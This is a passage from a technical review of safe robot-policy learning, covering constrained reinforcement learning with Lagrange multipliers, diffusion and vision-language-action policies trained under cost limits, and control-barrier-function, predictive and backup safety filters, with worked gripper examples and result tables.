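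The collapse probably happened because the cost term was too large. This version clips the cost score to between −3 and 3, then multiplies it by λ, which can be as high as 10. The cost term can therefore shift the exponent by up to 30 in either direction, so one or two candidates get nearly all the weight and the reward has little effect. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because this version also differs from RADPO in using the ordinary cost estimate instead of F.

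When Simsir and colleagues raised κ too far on one of the target tasks, the penalty outweighed the reward and the policy failed to learn. They describe F as a learning signal and explicitly say it is not a safety certificate.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy learns from a penalty only after proposing an unsafe action, and it may learn too little about rare situations. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a safety filter during training helps. Its policies are small conventional networks trained with PPO, not diffusion policies, and the robot executes the average action instead of a random sample.

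During training, the filter checks each proposed velocity against a control-barrier condition like LatentCBF's and makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it. The reward includes one penalty that grows with the amount by which the proposal violates the condition, and another that grows with the size of the filter's correction, up to a maximum. The policy therefore receives a lower reward for an unsafe proposal even though the robot never carries it out.

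One study compared four training methods on a task in which a point-shaped robot crosses a flat area with obstacles. Each policy had to reach its goal in 1,000 random layouts without hitting anything.

| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty nor filter | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
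| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter performed almost as well as the best policy when the filter was on, but with the filter off it performed worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. The filter had corrected every unsafe action the policy proposed during training, so nothing discouraged the policy from proposing them. An engineer who trains a policy this way has to keep the filter on the robot permanently.

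Combined training mostly fixed this, but most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty. Without the filter, the combined policy succeeded in only 8 more layouts per thousand than the penalty-only policy, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined policy's advantage was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances of about 20% of the top speed to the robot's motion. It then succeeded in 91.7% of the layouts without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only policy. With its filter running, the combined policy's success rate stayed at 99.0%.

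A policy with combined training also ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid with no filter at run time. The robot steered around obstacles when its commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed 0.30 m steps on which a policy without the safety training stumbled. The paper gives no success rates for these trials. In simulation, removing the filter raised the share of failed runs from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is far too high for a hard constraint.

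A finite penalty on unsafe actions might work less well for a diffusion policy than for a Gaussian one. A Gaussian policy can execute its average action, which discards the unlikely samples in the tails, where some of the unsafe ones may lie. A diffusion policy that has learned two routes around a bottle, one of them unsafe, cannot do this because its average action leads into the bottle. It has to draw a sample, and after training with any finite penalty, some samples still take the unsafe route.

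## Training under a limit on expected cost

In constrained training, an engineer sets a limit on expected cost, and an algorithm searches for the penalty weight λ that keeps the policy within that limit. With a fixed penalty, the engineer chooses λ directly and then finds out how many violations result.

### How the algorithm finds the multiplier

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, and a reward. A CMDP adds a cost c and a budget d, and the aim is to

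maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of a run under policy π. Many papers discount both totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for only 5% of one at the start, so a reviewer should check whether a stated budget refers to discounted cost.

The usual solution method turns the constraint into a price, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

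min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d ) ]

The expression in brackets is called the Lagrangian. For any fixed λ, the inner maximization is the penalty problem from the previous section, because λd is a constant. The outer minimization sets the price. Training alternates between the two: it improves the policy at the current λ, measures the policy's cost, and then updates

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_c − d ) )

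where η is a step size. A policy over budget makes λ rise, and a policy under budget makes it fall. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this procedure converges to the best policy within the budget if it has unlimited data. The reason is that CMDPs have no duality gap, which means that the min-max problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained one.

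For the gripper, we set the budget to 0.05 violations per decision and the step size to 5. The KL term stays in the objective with β = 1, and we assume that training finds the exact best policy for each λ. At λ = 0, 60% of choices are unsafe, so the first update raises λ to 5 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 2.75.

| Update | λ | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.75 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2.94 | 7.4% |
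| 3 | 3.06 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 3.14 | 6.1% |
| Limit | ln 28.5 ≈ 3.35 | 5% |

Until training brings the expected cost down to the limit, every policy it produces exceeds that limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about this and notes that physical systems often need other safeguards during training.

A larger step size does not help. With η = 50, λ jumps to 27.5, drifts back down, and then alternates between about 2.81 and 4.45. The unsafe share then alternates between 8.3% and 1.7%. Its average is exactly 5%, but half of the policies are over budget, and training may stop on one of them.

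Constrained Policy Optimization, an older method, applies the limit on expected cost at each update. It estimates how a small change in the network's weights would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. These estimates normally require action probabilities, so the method is hard to use with a diffusion policy.

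### A correct answer to a different question

At λ = 3.35, the algorithm has solved the gripper problem as specified. Both sides earn the same reward, so the best policy is the one closest to the demonstrations among those with an unsafe share of at most 5%. Reducing the share to 4% would move the policy further from the demonstrations without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy still sends the gripper into the person's arm in 5% of decisions. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one collision is 99.4%. More data or a better network would only make the policy match that 5% more accurately.

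Setting the budget to zero does not turn this into a hard constraint. No finite λ removes the left route, so λ keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With a step size of 5, about one decision in 5,000 is still unsafe after 1,000 updates.

The budget also limits only the average over situations. Suppose the person's arm is on the table in 5% of the training situations. The original policy goes left in 60% of those, so 3% of all its decisions are unsafe. That is already within the budget, so λ stays at zero and training does not change the policy. Even a policy that hit the arm every time it was there would meet the budget exactly. An engineer can set a separate budget for each kind of situation, but only for kinds that someone has anticipated.

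### Why denoising makes the multiplier harder to tune

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, examined what happens when a diffusion policy learns under a budget by trial and error, without demonstrations. Their method uses two critics, one for future reward, Q(x, a), and one for future cost, Q_c(x, a), and combines them as

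L(x, a) = −Q(x, a) + λ( Q_c(x, a) − d )

The ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−L/β), which is the reweighting formula with a uniform distribution in place of the demonstrations. L is lower for good, low-cost actions. Each denoising step moves a noisy action toward lower L, using an average of the slopes of L at points sampled around the current action, with more weight on points where L is lower.

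The gradient of L is −∇Q + λ∇Q_c. Early in training, both critics are inaccurate and have many spurious local maxima and minima. The multiplier λ depends on the same inaccurate cost estimates, and each change in λ also changes L. While λ is too small, denoising keeps producing actions with high reward and high cost. In the experiments with this plain Lagrangian, λ oscillated and the policy repeatedly violated the constraint.

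Their remedy, Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD), replaces L with

L_A(x, a) = −Q(x, a) + ( max(0, λ + ρ( Q_c(x, a) − d ))² − λ² ) / (2ρ)

where ρ is a positive constant. The slope of L_A is

−∇Q + max(0, λ + ρ( Q_c − d )) ∇Q_c

so each action in effect has its own multiplier, which grows with its predicted cost. An action over budget meets resistance even when λ is zero. If an action is far enough under budget, its cost has no influence at all.

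A theorem describes how this changes the shape of the landscape. Wherever λ + ρ(Q_c − d) is positive, the matrix of second derivatives is

∇²L_A = ∇²L + ρ ∇Q_c ∇Q_cᵀ + ρ( Q_c − d ) ∇²Q_c

The middle term can only add upward curvature, and the last term vanishes where the predicted cost equals the budget. Near that boundary, the landscape therefore gains upward curvature in directions where the cost changes. The theorem assumes that both critics are bounded and smooth. It does not guarantee that the landscape is convex, even at the boundary, because L may curve downward more strongly than the middle term curves upward.

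The theorem also states that the optimal policy stays the same, but this relies on assumptions that are harder to accept. The proof requires every action that the optimal policy samples to be within budget, and exactly on budget if λ is positive. A CMDP requires this only of the average cost. In the gripper example, an action costs either 0 or 1, so no action is exactly on the budget of 0.05. With λ = 3.35 and ρ = 1, the augmented formula gives an unsafe share of 3.2% instead of 5%. The updates would then lower λ to 2.90, which brings the share back to 5%. When costs take more than two values, adjusting λ generally cannot restore the original distribution.

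Cheng and colleagues tested ALGD on simulated driving and running tasks, where it met the cost limit on every task and earned competitive rewards. The multiplier was also much steadier than with the plain Lagrangian. Adding the same augmented penalty to a conventional Gaussian policy did not help consistently, which suggests that the diffusion policy also contributes to the results. Averaging slopes over more points made training steadier with little extra computing time. On one task, going from 2 to 16 points raised the time from 5.3 to 5.9 milliseconds.

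Later tests of ALGD were less favourable. Simsir and colleagues found that the released code contains an additional loss term that the paper does not describe, and that the method learned nothing useful without it. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain ALGD's results. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026), whose first author also worked on ALGD, reports a rerun on HalfCheetah, the running robot, in which ALGD's average cost was 42.0 against a budget of 25.

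### Budgets for large robot models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to these models in *SafeVLA*. They specified the safety requirements, searched for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, trained the policy under cost limits, and tested it on targeted cases. According to a third-party summary, PaperNotes' *SafeVLA*, the cost of violations fell by 83.58% while task performance rose by 3.85%. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a safety layer that acts while the robot is running, objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce the boundary at run time.

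Training on a real robot also causes real safety violations. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by training a VLA inside a video world model, which predicts future camera frames from proposed actions. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, the limit is 0.2, and the multiplier's step size is 0.05. The policy chooses among discrete action tokens instead of using diffusion, but the multiplier works the same way.

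In simulation, the policy completed 53.25% of runs without a collision when obstacles were placed as in training, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. When obstacles were in new positions, the collision-free rates were 49.62% and 49.50%. With obstacles placed as in training, the policy completed 64.50% of runs overall, so about one successful run in six involved a collision. On a real Franka arm, it completed 76% of runs overall and 70% of runs without a collision, though the number of trials was modest.

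The initial value of the multiplier λ had a large effect on the results. On one task, starting at 0.2 gave a safe success rate of 58%, while starting at 0.6 gave 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and because cost cannot be negative, λ can fall by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per update, so the starting value acts much like a hand-picked penalty.

The predicted cost of the selected policy was 0.101, about half the budget. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that a deployed robot would satisfy the original constraint. The cost is one network's estimate, based largely on another network's predictions of what will happen.

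### Pursuing reward only where safety is possible

A stricter approach is to learn from which states the robot can still avoid a violation, and to maximize reward only there. It uses the reachability value V(x), the worst future margin if the robot acts as safely as it can, and S(x, a), the same value when the robot first takes action a. Safe Score Matching, the method of Li and colleagues, aims for this distribution:

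- if V(x) ≥ 0, probability proportional to exp(α₁Q(x, a)) for actions with S(x, a) ≥ 0, and zero for all others;
- if V(x) < 0, probability proportional to exp(α₂S(x, a)).

α₁ and α₂ are positive constants. The zero is something that no finite penalty can produce. In the gripper example, the right side is free, so V is positive and the target excludes the left route completely, no matter how many demonstrations used it. When a violation has become unavoidable, the reward drops out and the policy tries to make the violation as mild as possible.

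The trained policy only approximates this target. Its denoising network learns to follow the slope of Q where the safety critic accepts both the state and the action, and the slope of S where the state can no longer be made safe. For a rejected action in a safe state, the target probability is zero and has no defined slope, so the implementation must supply its own guidance. This training does not guarantee that denoising will avoid ending on a rejected action.

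Computing V also requires finding the safest action. The program takes one sample from the policy, adds random variations of it, and keeps the candidate with the best S. If it misses a safe action, it may err on the side of caution by treating a safe state as unsafe. On a simulated quadrotor, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations, but the aircraft finished further from its target. Drawing independent samples from the policy instead worked much worse, because they clustered around the policy's modes and missed safer actions between them.

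Li and colleagues compared several methods on two tasks with speed limits, each with five random seeds. CAL is a budget method, while RAC and RESPO use reachability. All three use conventional policies. The table gives average reward and the average number of steps over the speed limit.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 2631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
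| ALGD | 2695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | 5014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 2323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 2754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |

Safe Score Matching had by far the lowest costs, with little or no loss of reward compared with ALGD. But aiming at a hard constraint does not ensure that the trained policy will obey it. RAC also aims at one, and two of its five HalfCheetah runs produced policies that broke the limit at almost every step. Even Safe Score Matching had a period of higher cost in its first 100,000 training steps. It had the best result on the main performance measure in each of three simulated flight tasks, but Li and colleagues have not yet tested it on a real robot.

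*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies the same split to VLAs. During training, a safety critic assigns a safety value to the policy's mean action in each situation. If the value is above a small threshold, the policy receives an ordinary reward update with no safety penalty. Otherwise the reward has no effect, and the update moves the mean action toward a higher safety value. A cost budget adjusts only the strength of these safety updates, so it cannot make the robot overly conservative in situations that the critic rates as safe.

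The critic needs a safety margin for every camera frame. In two of the five test environments, a vision-language model scores each frame on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading toward it. A simple statistical model then converts the weighted total of these scores into a margin, using labels that record only whether anything unsafe happened during the whole run. The other three use similar questions suited to their tasks. The finished policy runs without the vision-language model or the critic.

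Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, starting from the same pretrained models and using the same amount of training. Each method had 200 test runs per environment. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

| Environment | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
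| Simple car | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka reaching | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

They report that cost fell by 57% on average and that success rose by 0.13. The success figure agrees with the table, but the table's costs give a reduction of 55% when summed across environments, or 47% when the five separate reductions are averaged. Either way the improvement is substantial, but even in the best environment about a third of the runs missed the goal or violated the constraint.

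In an additional experiment on the TurtleBot task, Tayal and Nambi kept their safety critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state. Success was 0.33 and cost was 7.80. SafeVLA's cost was 14.6, so most of the cost reduction on this task seems to come from the critic and the way it was trained. The gain in success comes from switching the penalty off in safe states. In another version, the critic learned from a plain collision signal instead of the vision-language scores, which reduced cost further, to 2.80, but success dropped to 0.31.

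ShieldVLA would need changes to train a diffusion policy because it tests the mean action, which may lie between two good routes.

### Moving a pretrained policy toward safety

Someone who downloads a pretrained policy may have neither its demonstrations nor a reward function for the task. PACT, introduced by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, manages without both. It looks for the policy closest to the pretrained policy p that satisfies a set of cost limits:

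minimize KL(π ‖ p) subject to E[c_k] ≤ d_k for every cost c_k

For fixed multipliers λ_k, the solution π* is proportional to p × exp(−Σ λ_k c_k), which is the reweighting formula without a reward. Wu and colleagues choose the multipliers in advance and never adjust them to the measured cost, so the budgets d_k appear only in constants and have no effect on the result.

Training starts with a teacher, which is the pretrained policy modified to also adjust the action in the direction that lowers the costs at each of the last few denoising steps. These adjustments require differentiable cost functions and information such as exact object positions, which a simulator can provide. A student network then learns to reproduce the teacher's denoising steps on actions that the student generates itself. Once trained, the student needs no cost functions or extra sensors. The adjustments cover only the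 last 3% of the noise schedule, when a sample's route is usually already set, so they can correct a motion but probably can't move it from one side of a bottle to the other.

Applying the full multipliers at once made the policies lose their ability to do the task. PACT therefore increases them gradually over several iterations, each starting from the previous policy. Suppose one iteration adds a fraction Δη of the final multipliers, and let ℓ be the weighted total cost. The new policy minimizes

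KL(π ‖ π_old) + Δη E[ℓ]

The old policy is a candidate, with a KL divergence of zero. The new policy must score at least as well, so its expected cost cannot be higher, and its KL divergence from the old policy is at most Δη times the range of ℓ. This argument assumes that costs are bounded and that every iteration is solved exactly, but a trained network only approximates the exact solution.

Wu and colleagues tested four pretrained policies on seven simulated two-armed tasks. The costs covered poking objects, misalignment and wrong rotation. A run counted as safe only if it met all the safety requirements.

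| Pretrained policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Safety and success improved together, probably because the same errors cause both kinds of failure. A gripper misaligned with a bottle may poke it and fail to pick it up. Requiring the robot to stay away from a bystander's arm would not necessarily improve its success at the task.

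On a real robot, PACT raised the safe rate by 36.0% across four tasks: pouring water, inserting a nail, handing over an egg and assembling a graphics card. But in simulation, 35% to 59% of runs were still unsafe after training. Wu and colleagues describe PACT as a way to reduce risk, not a formal guarantee of safety.

### When the safety estimate is wrong

Even a target that gives unsafe actions zero probability depends on a critic to identify them. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds some ε, the critic can accept an unsafe action only if the action's true safety value lies between −ε and 0, and that requiring an estimated value of at least ε prevents these mistakes. Their experiments used no such margin. More importantly, the proof assumes the error bound, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know when it holds, because the critic learns from data that change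 with the policy.

A critic's worst error matters more than its average error. In the gripper example, the true safety value of an offset y is y − 0.10. A critic that is wrong by 0.05 m might accept an offset of +0.05 m, but the policy almost never produces one, since its right-hand route is centred on +0.30 m. A critic has to be wrong by 0.40 m to accept the middle of the left-hand route, at −0.30 m. A critic that does not detect the person's arm makes this mistake, and its average error can still be very small if arms are rare in the test data. Cost critics are especially unreliable in states unlike their training data.

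Li and colleagues measured such mistakes by having each method classify starting states as safe or unsafe and then running its policy from them. The false-safe rate is the share of states classified as safe from which the policy then violated the constraint. A reviewer should ask for this rate for each type of hazard, since an overall rate can hide a hazard that the critic always misses.

PACT uses explicit cost functions instead of a learned critic, but these functions still depend on knowing where the objects are. In their real-robot experiments, Wu and colleagues estimated these positions with a 3D vision system. They warn that its mistakes, for example when one object hides another, can carry over into the safety training. The finished policy has no separate check to catch the resulting unsafe action.

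## Filtering actions with a control barrier function

A safety filter checks each of the policy's commands before it reaches the robot's motors. Unlike training, it can rule out an unsafe command completely, and it works with a policy that can't be retrained. A widely used design relies on a control barrier function, or CBF, which limits how fast the robot can approach the edge of the safe set and lowers that limit to zero at the edge. LatentCBF and CBF-RL use versions of it.

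### A speed limit that shrinks with the margin

As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*, the idea dates from the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary. Because motion is continuous, h must reach 0 before it can become negative, so the system cannot leave the set if h cannot fall at that point.

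Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, which is too late to start slowing down. Forbidding h to fall anywhere would be too strict, because a gripper could then never move closer to a hand than it already is. The CBF condition lies between the two:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under command u, and α is a positive constant, measured per second. (The general form replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) At h = 0 this is Nagumo's condition. Further inside the safe set, h may fall, but no faster than an exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) and h never becomes negative. If something pushes the robot slightly outside the set, the condition requires h to rise, which brings the robot back.

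A safety function h counts as a CBF only if every state has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition. Usually there are many, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command u_π:

minimize ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The robot's motion is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. The constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. With one constraint, no limits on u, and a robot whose command is simply its velocity (ẋ = u), the solution is a formula. Let s = ∇h · u_π + αh. Then

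- if s ≥ 0, u = u_π;
- if s < 0, u = u_π − s ∇h / ‖∇h‖².

When h is the distance to the obstacle, ∇h points directly away from the obstacle and has length 1. The filter then removes only the excess speed toward the obstacle and does not change sideways motion.

Suppose a gripper is 0.35 m from a resting hand and must stay at least 0.10 m away, so h = 0.25 m. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m/s. The policy outputs 0.8 m/s, and the filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s. After 0.1 s at that speed, h is 0.20 m and the limit is 0.4 m/s. After another 0.1 s, the limit is 0.32 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding a faster approach, the gripper slows as it nears the 0.10 m boundary and does not cross it.

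When a hand moves toward the gripper, its approach speed is subtracted from the gripper's speed limit. If the hand approaches at 0.3 m/s, the limit at h = 0.25 m drops from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s, and at h = 0.10 m the gripper has to back away at 0.1 m/s. The filter needs a measurement or estimate of the hand's velocity to make this adjustment.

A real filter updates its command at intervals of Δt and holds it in between. If the gripper always moves at the limit, then

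h_next = (1 − αΔt) h

With α = 2 and Δt = 0.1 s, h shrinks by a fifth at each update. If αΔt is greater than 1, the factor 1 − αΔt is negative and the gripper overshoots the boundary. If the filter ran only every 0.8 s, as often as Atlas usually replans, the gripper would travel 0.40 m between updates at 0.5 m/s and end up 5 cm past the hand's position. A reviewer therefore needs to know both α and the update interval. Keeping αΔt ≤ 1 is enough to prevent overshoot only in simple cases like this one, where the distance changes at a constant rate between updates.

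### When no permitted command satisfies the condition

Suppose the hand approaches at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in the industrial standard. At h = 0.25 m, the gripper must retreat at 1.1 m/s. If its top speed is 1 m/s, the quadratic program has no solution. The distance minus 0.10 m is not a valid CBF for this robot and hand, because the set it describes is not control-invariant.

Constraints that can each be satisfied alone can also conflict. Suppose a gripper is between two hands, each 0.15 m away and approaching at 0.3 m/s. With the same α and minimum distance, it must move away from both hands at 0.2 m/s, which is impossible. Moving upward does not help, because at first it changes neither distance.

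Robots controlled through force or acceleration raise a different problem. A new command cannot change the arm's velocity instantly, so if h depends only on position, ḣ does not contain the command and the condition cannot restrict it. A higher-order CBF applies the condition twice. It defines h₁ = ḣ + p₁h, with a positive constant p₁, and requires

ḣ₁ ≥ −p₂ h₁

This inequality does contain the acceleration. If it keeps h₁ nonnegative, then ḣ ≥ −p₁h, which keeps h nonnegative. This works only if the robot starts with both h and h₁ nonnegative.

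For a gripper already moving at 0.8 m/s with h = 0.25 m, that requires p₁ ≥ 3.2. At p₁ = 3.2, the filter must brake at 2.56 m/s² or more. If the arm can brake at only 2 m/s², the program has no solution, even though the arm could stop within 0.16 m and stay clear of the hand. With p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 10, the same arm never needs more than about 1.8 m/s², so the program remains solvable. The choice of constants can therefore determine whether the filter works. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify regions where a solution exists and help to select a constant. The tests also identify conflicts that no choice of that constant can resolve. They cover only linear systems with linear safety functions, which excludes most arm motions.

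Another remedy starts from a manoeuvre the robot can certainly carry out, such as braking. The engineer defines h(x) as the smallest safety margin the robot would encounter if it began the manoeuvre now. Ames and colleagues show that under mild conditions this h is a valid CBF and the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the CBF condition, so the program always has a solution. The safety function based on stopping distance works the same way. However, the filter needs the gradient of h, which describes how the outcome of the whole manoeuvre changes with the starting state, and finding it requires heavy computation for robots with many joints.

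Engineers can also add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty in the objective. Ames and colleagues add slack to the target-reaching constraint and keep the safety constraint strict. Slack on the safety constraint would keep the program solvable but turn the hard constraint back into a penalty. A reviewer should ask how often the solver used slack or failed, and what the robot did then. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists requirements for a safety filter that include a fallback for failed optimization and up-to-date state estimates with justifiable error bounds.

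### Wrong models and late measurements

The condition limits only the predicted change in h, so if the robot model is wrong, the real h can fall faster than the condition allows. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a somewhat larger set. If the arm can move up to 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, h can fall to −0.05/2 = −0.025 m, so the gripper can come within 0.075 m of the hand. Raising the required distance from 0.10 m to 0.125 m keeps the gripper at least 0.10 m away, provided that 0.05 m/s is the largest error.

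Perception errors can be much larger. Bricher and Müller's depth camera had an error of about 0.15 m in a person's position, more than the 0.10 m minimum in the example. A gripper that stops at a measured distance of 0.10 m could already be touching the hand. If the image is also 0.1 s old and the hand moves at 1.6 m/s, the hand may be another 0.16 m closer. The filtered action would still satisfy every constraint in the quadratic program, because the constraints use the measured h.

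### Safe but stuck

A filter that works perfectly can still stop the robot permanently. In the example, the gripper heads straight for the hand, so the filter keeps slowing it and nothing pushes it to either side.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this happens with controllers that would reach their target from any starting point without a filter. With the filter, the robot can come to rest at new points, all on the boundary of the safe set. For a velocity-controlled robot with the filter above, these are the points where the original command is directed straight into the obstacle. Retuning α or choosing a different h for the same safe set does not remove them.

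For motion in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, the number of these resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. If there is only one, it is a saddle point, and the robot moves away from it unless it approaches along one exact line. Other resting points can be stable and attract the robot from a whole region. Mestres and colleagues describe a non-convex obstacle for which stable resting points exist whichever stabilizing controller the engineer chooses. They also show that a filter can make a robot circle forever or drift further and further away, though in some cases suitable parameters prevent this.

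The counting results do not apply directly to a diffusion policy, because it is not a controller of this kind. The policy can still get stuck in the same way if successive chunks direct the robot toward the hand. It may be able to generate another route, but a filter that receives only one action has no information about that route.

### Filters that plan an escape

A CBF filter compares only the current value of h with its current rate of change, so h must be designed to account for future states. Predictive safety filters, reachability analysis and backup plans compute those states explicitly.

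Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) introduced a predictive safety filter for nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. At every time step, the filter searches for a sequence of N commands whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's. The predicted states must all satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For an arm, this set could be positions where it stands still at a safe distance. The robot executes the first command, and the filter then plans again.

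If the program finds no new plan at the next step, the robot can follow the rest of the previous one, which still ends in the terminal set. The filter therefore stays safe even when the optimization fails, as long as it found a plan at the start and the model is correct. When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the constraints along the plan to leave room for prediction errors. This guarantees that the whole run is safe with a chosen probability, which is a chance constraint, not a hard one. Around people, the plan must also allow for how they might move after the robot commits to it.

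In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softened constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

Reachability analysis does most of its computation in advance, to find the safety value V(x). At run time, a least-restrictive filter, like the one in the Skittles test, switches to the safest action when V gets close to zero. According to *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), this switching often makes the robot either overly cautious or jerky, and computing V on a grid typically works only for systems with fewer than six state dimensions. V also depends on where the obstacles are, so each V is valid for only one environment (*Learning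 Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). If someone moved a bottle, an engineer would have to recompute V or have already computed it for a range of obstacle positions.

Neural networks extend the method to much larger problems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate learned value functions for test problems with up to 80 dimensions. A filter trained on observations with over 16,000 dimensions also avoided collisions on racetracks not used in training and on a physical model car. As with the learned critics in constrained training, these results do not bound the network's worst error.

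Backup-based filters need only one manoeuvre that leads to safety, such as braking or retreating. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*:

- Backup CBF simulates the manoeuvre from the current state and uses the smallest margin along the way as h. A quadratic program then adjusts the policy's command.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the policy for one update interval, followed by the manoeuvre. If the simulated path is safe, the policy's command goes through. Otherwise the robot starts the manoeuvre.
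- Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the policy could run before a safe switch to the manoeuvre. If that time is above zero, the policy continues.

Gatekeeper accepts the policy's command in every state where shielding does, because gatekeeper's search includes the one-interval switch. In one simulation, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle that filled the hallway's whole width and moved twice as fast as the robot repeatedly swept through. The backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket.

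| Filter | Time the policy's command went through unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |

Backup CBF and shielding kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then continued to the goal, because it could still switch to the backup later. The figures are averages of five trials, and the task suits gatekeeper's longer search. The search requires predicting the policy's actions, in this case for up to 10 seconds. This is easy within a diffusion policy's current chunk, because those actions have already been generated. Beyond the chunk, the program would have to predict new camera images and noise samples. Kim, Menon and colleagues note that gatekeeper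 behaves almost like shielding when the search horizon is short.

Backup CBF also has a theoretical complication because it imposes infinitely many constraints, one for every instant of the manoeuvre, and a computer can check only finitely many. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong et al., 2026) extends CBF theory to this case and examines when a finite number of constraints can replace the infinite set.

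| Method | What the engineer must supply | What the computer does at run time |
|---|---|---|
| CBF filter | robot model and a valid h | solves a small quadratic program |
| Predictive safety filter | robot model with error bounds, terminal safe set and its controller | optimizes a whole sequence of commands |
| Reachability filter | robot model, failure states, and V computed or learned in advance | looks up V and the safest action |
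| Backup-based filter | robot model, backup manoeuvre and the safe set where it ends | simulates the manoeuvre from one or more states |

All four depend on the robot model and on knowing where the obstacles are.

### Adding a CBF to a vision-language-action model

*VLSA* describes a CBF layer called AEGIS that works with existing vision-language-action models without retraining them. The main difficulty is obtaining h from camera images. Given the instruction and a view of the scene, a vision-language model outputs the name of the one object most likely to get in the way, for example "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a point cloud. The program then removes outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.

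The quadratic program then adjusts the robot's commands 20 times per second with α = 10, so αΔt is 0.5, well below 1. It takes 0.356 ms per step, less than 2% of the full control cycle.

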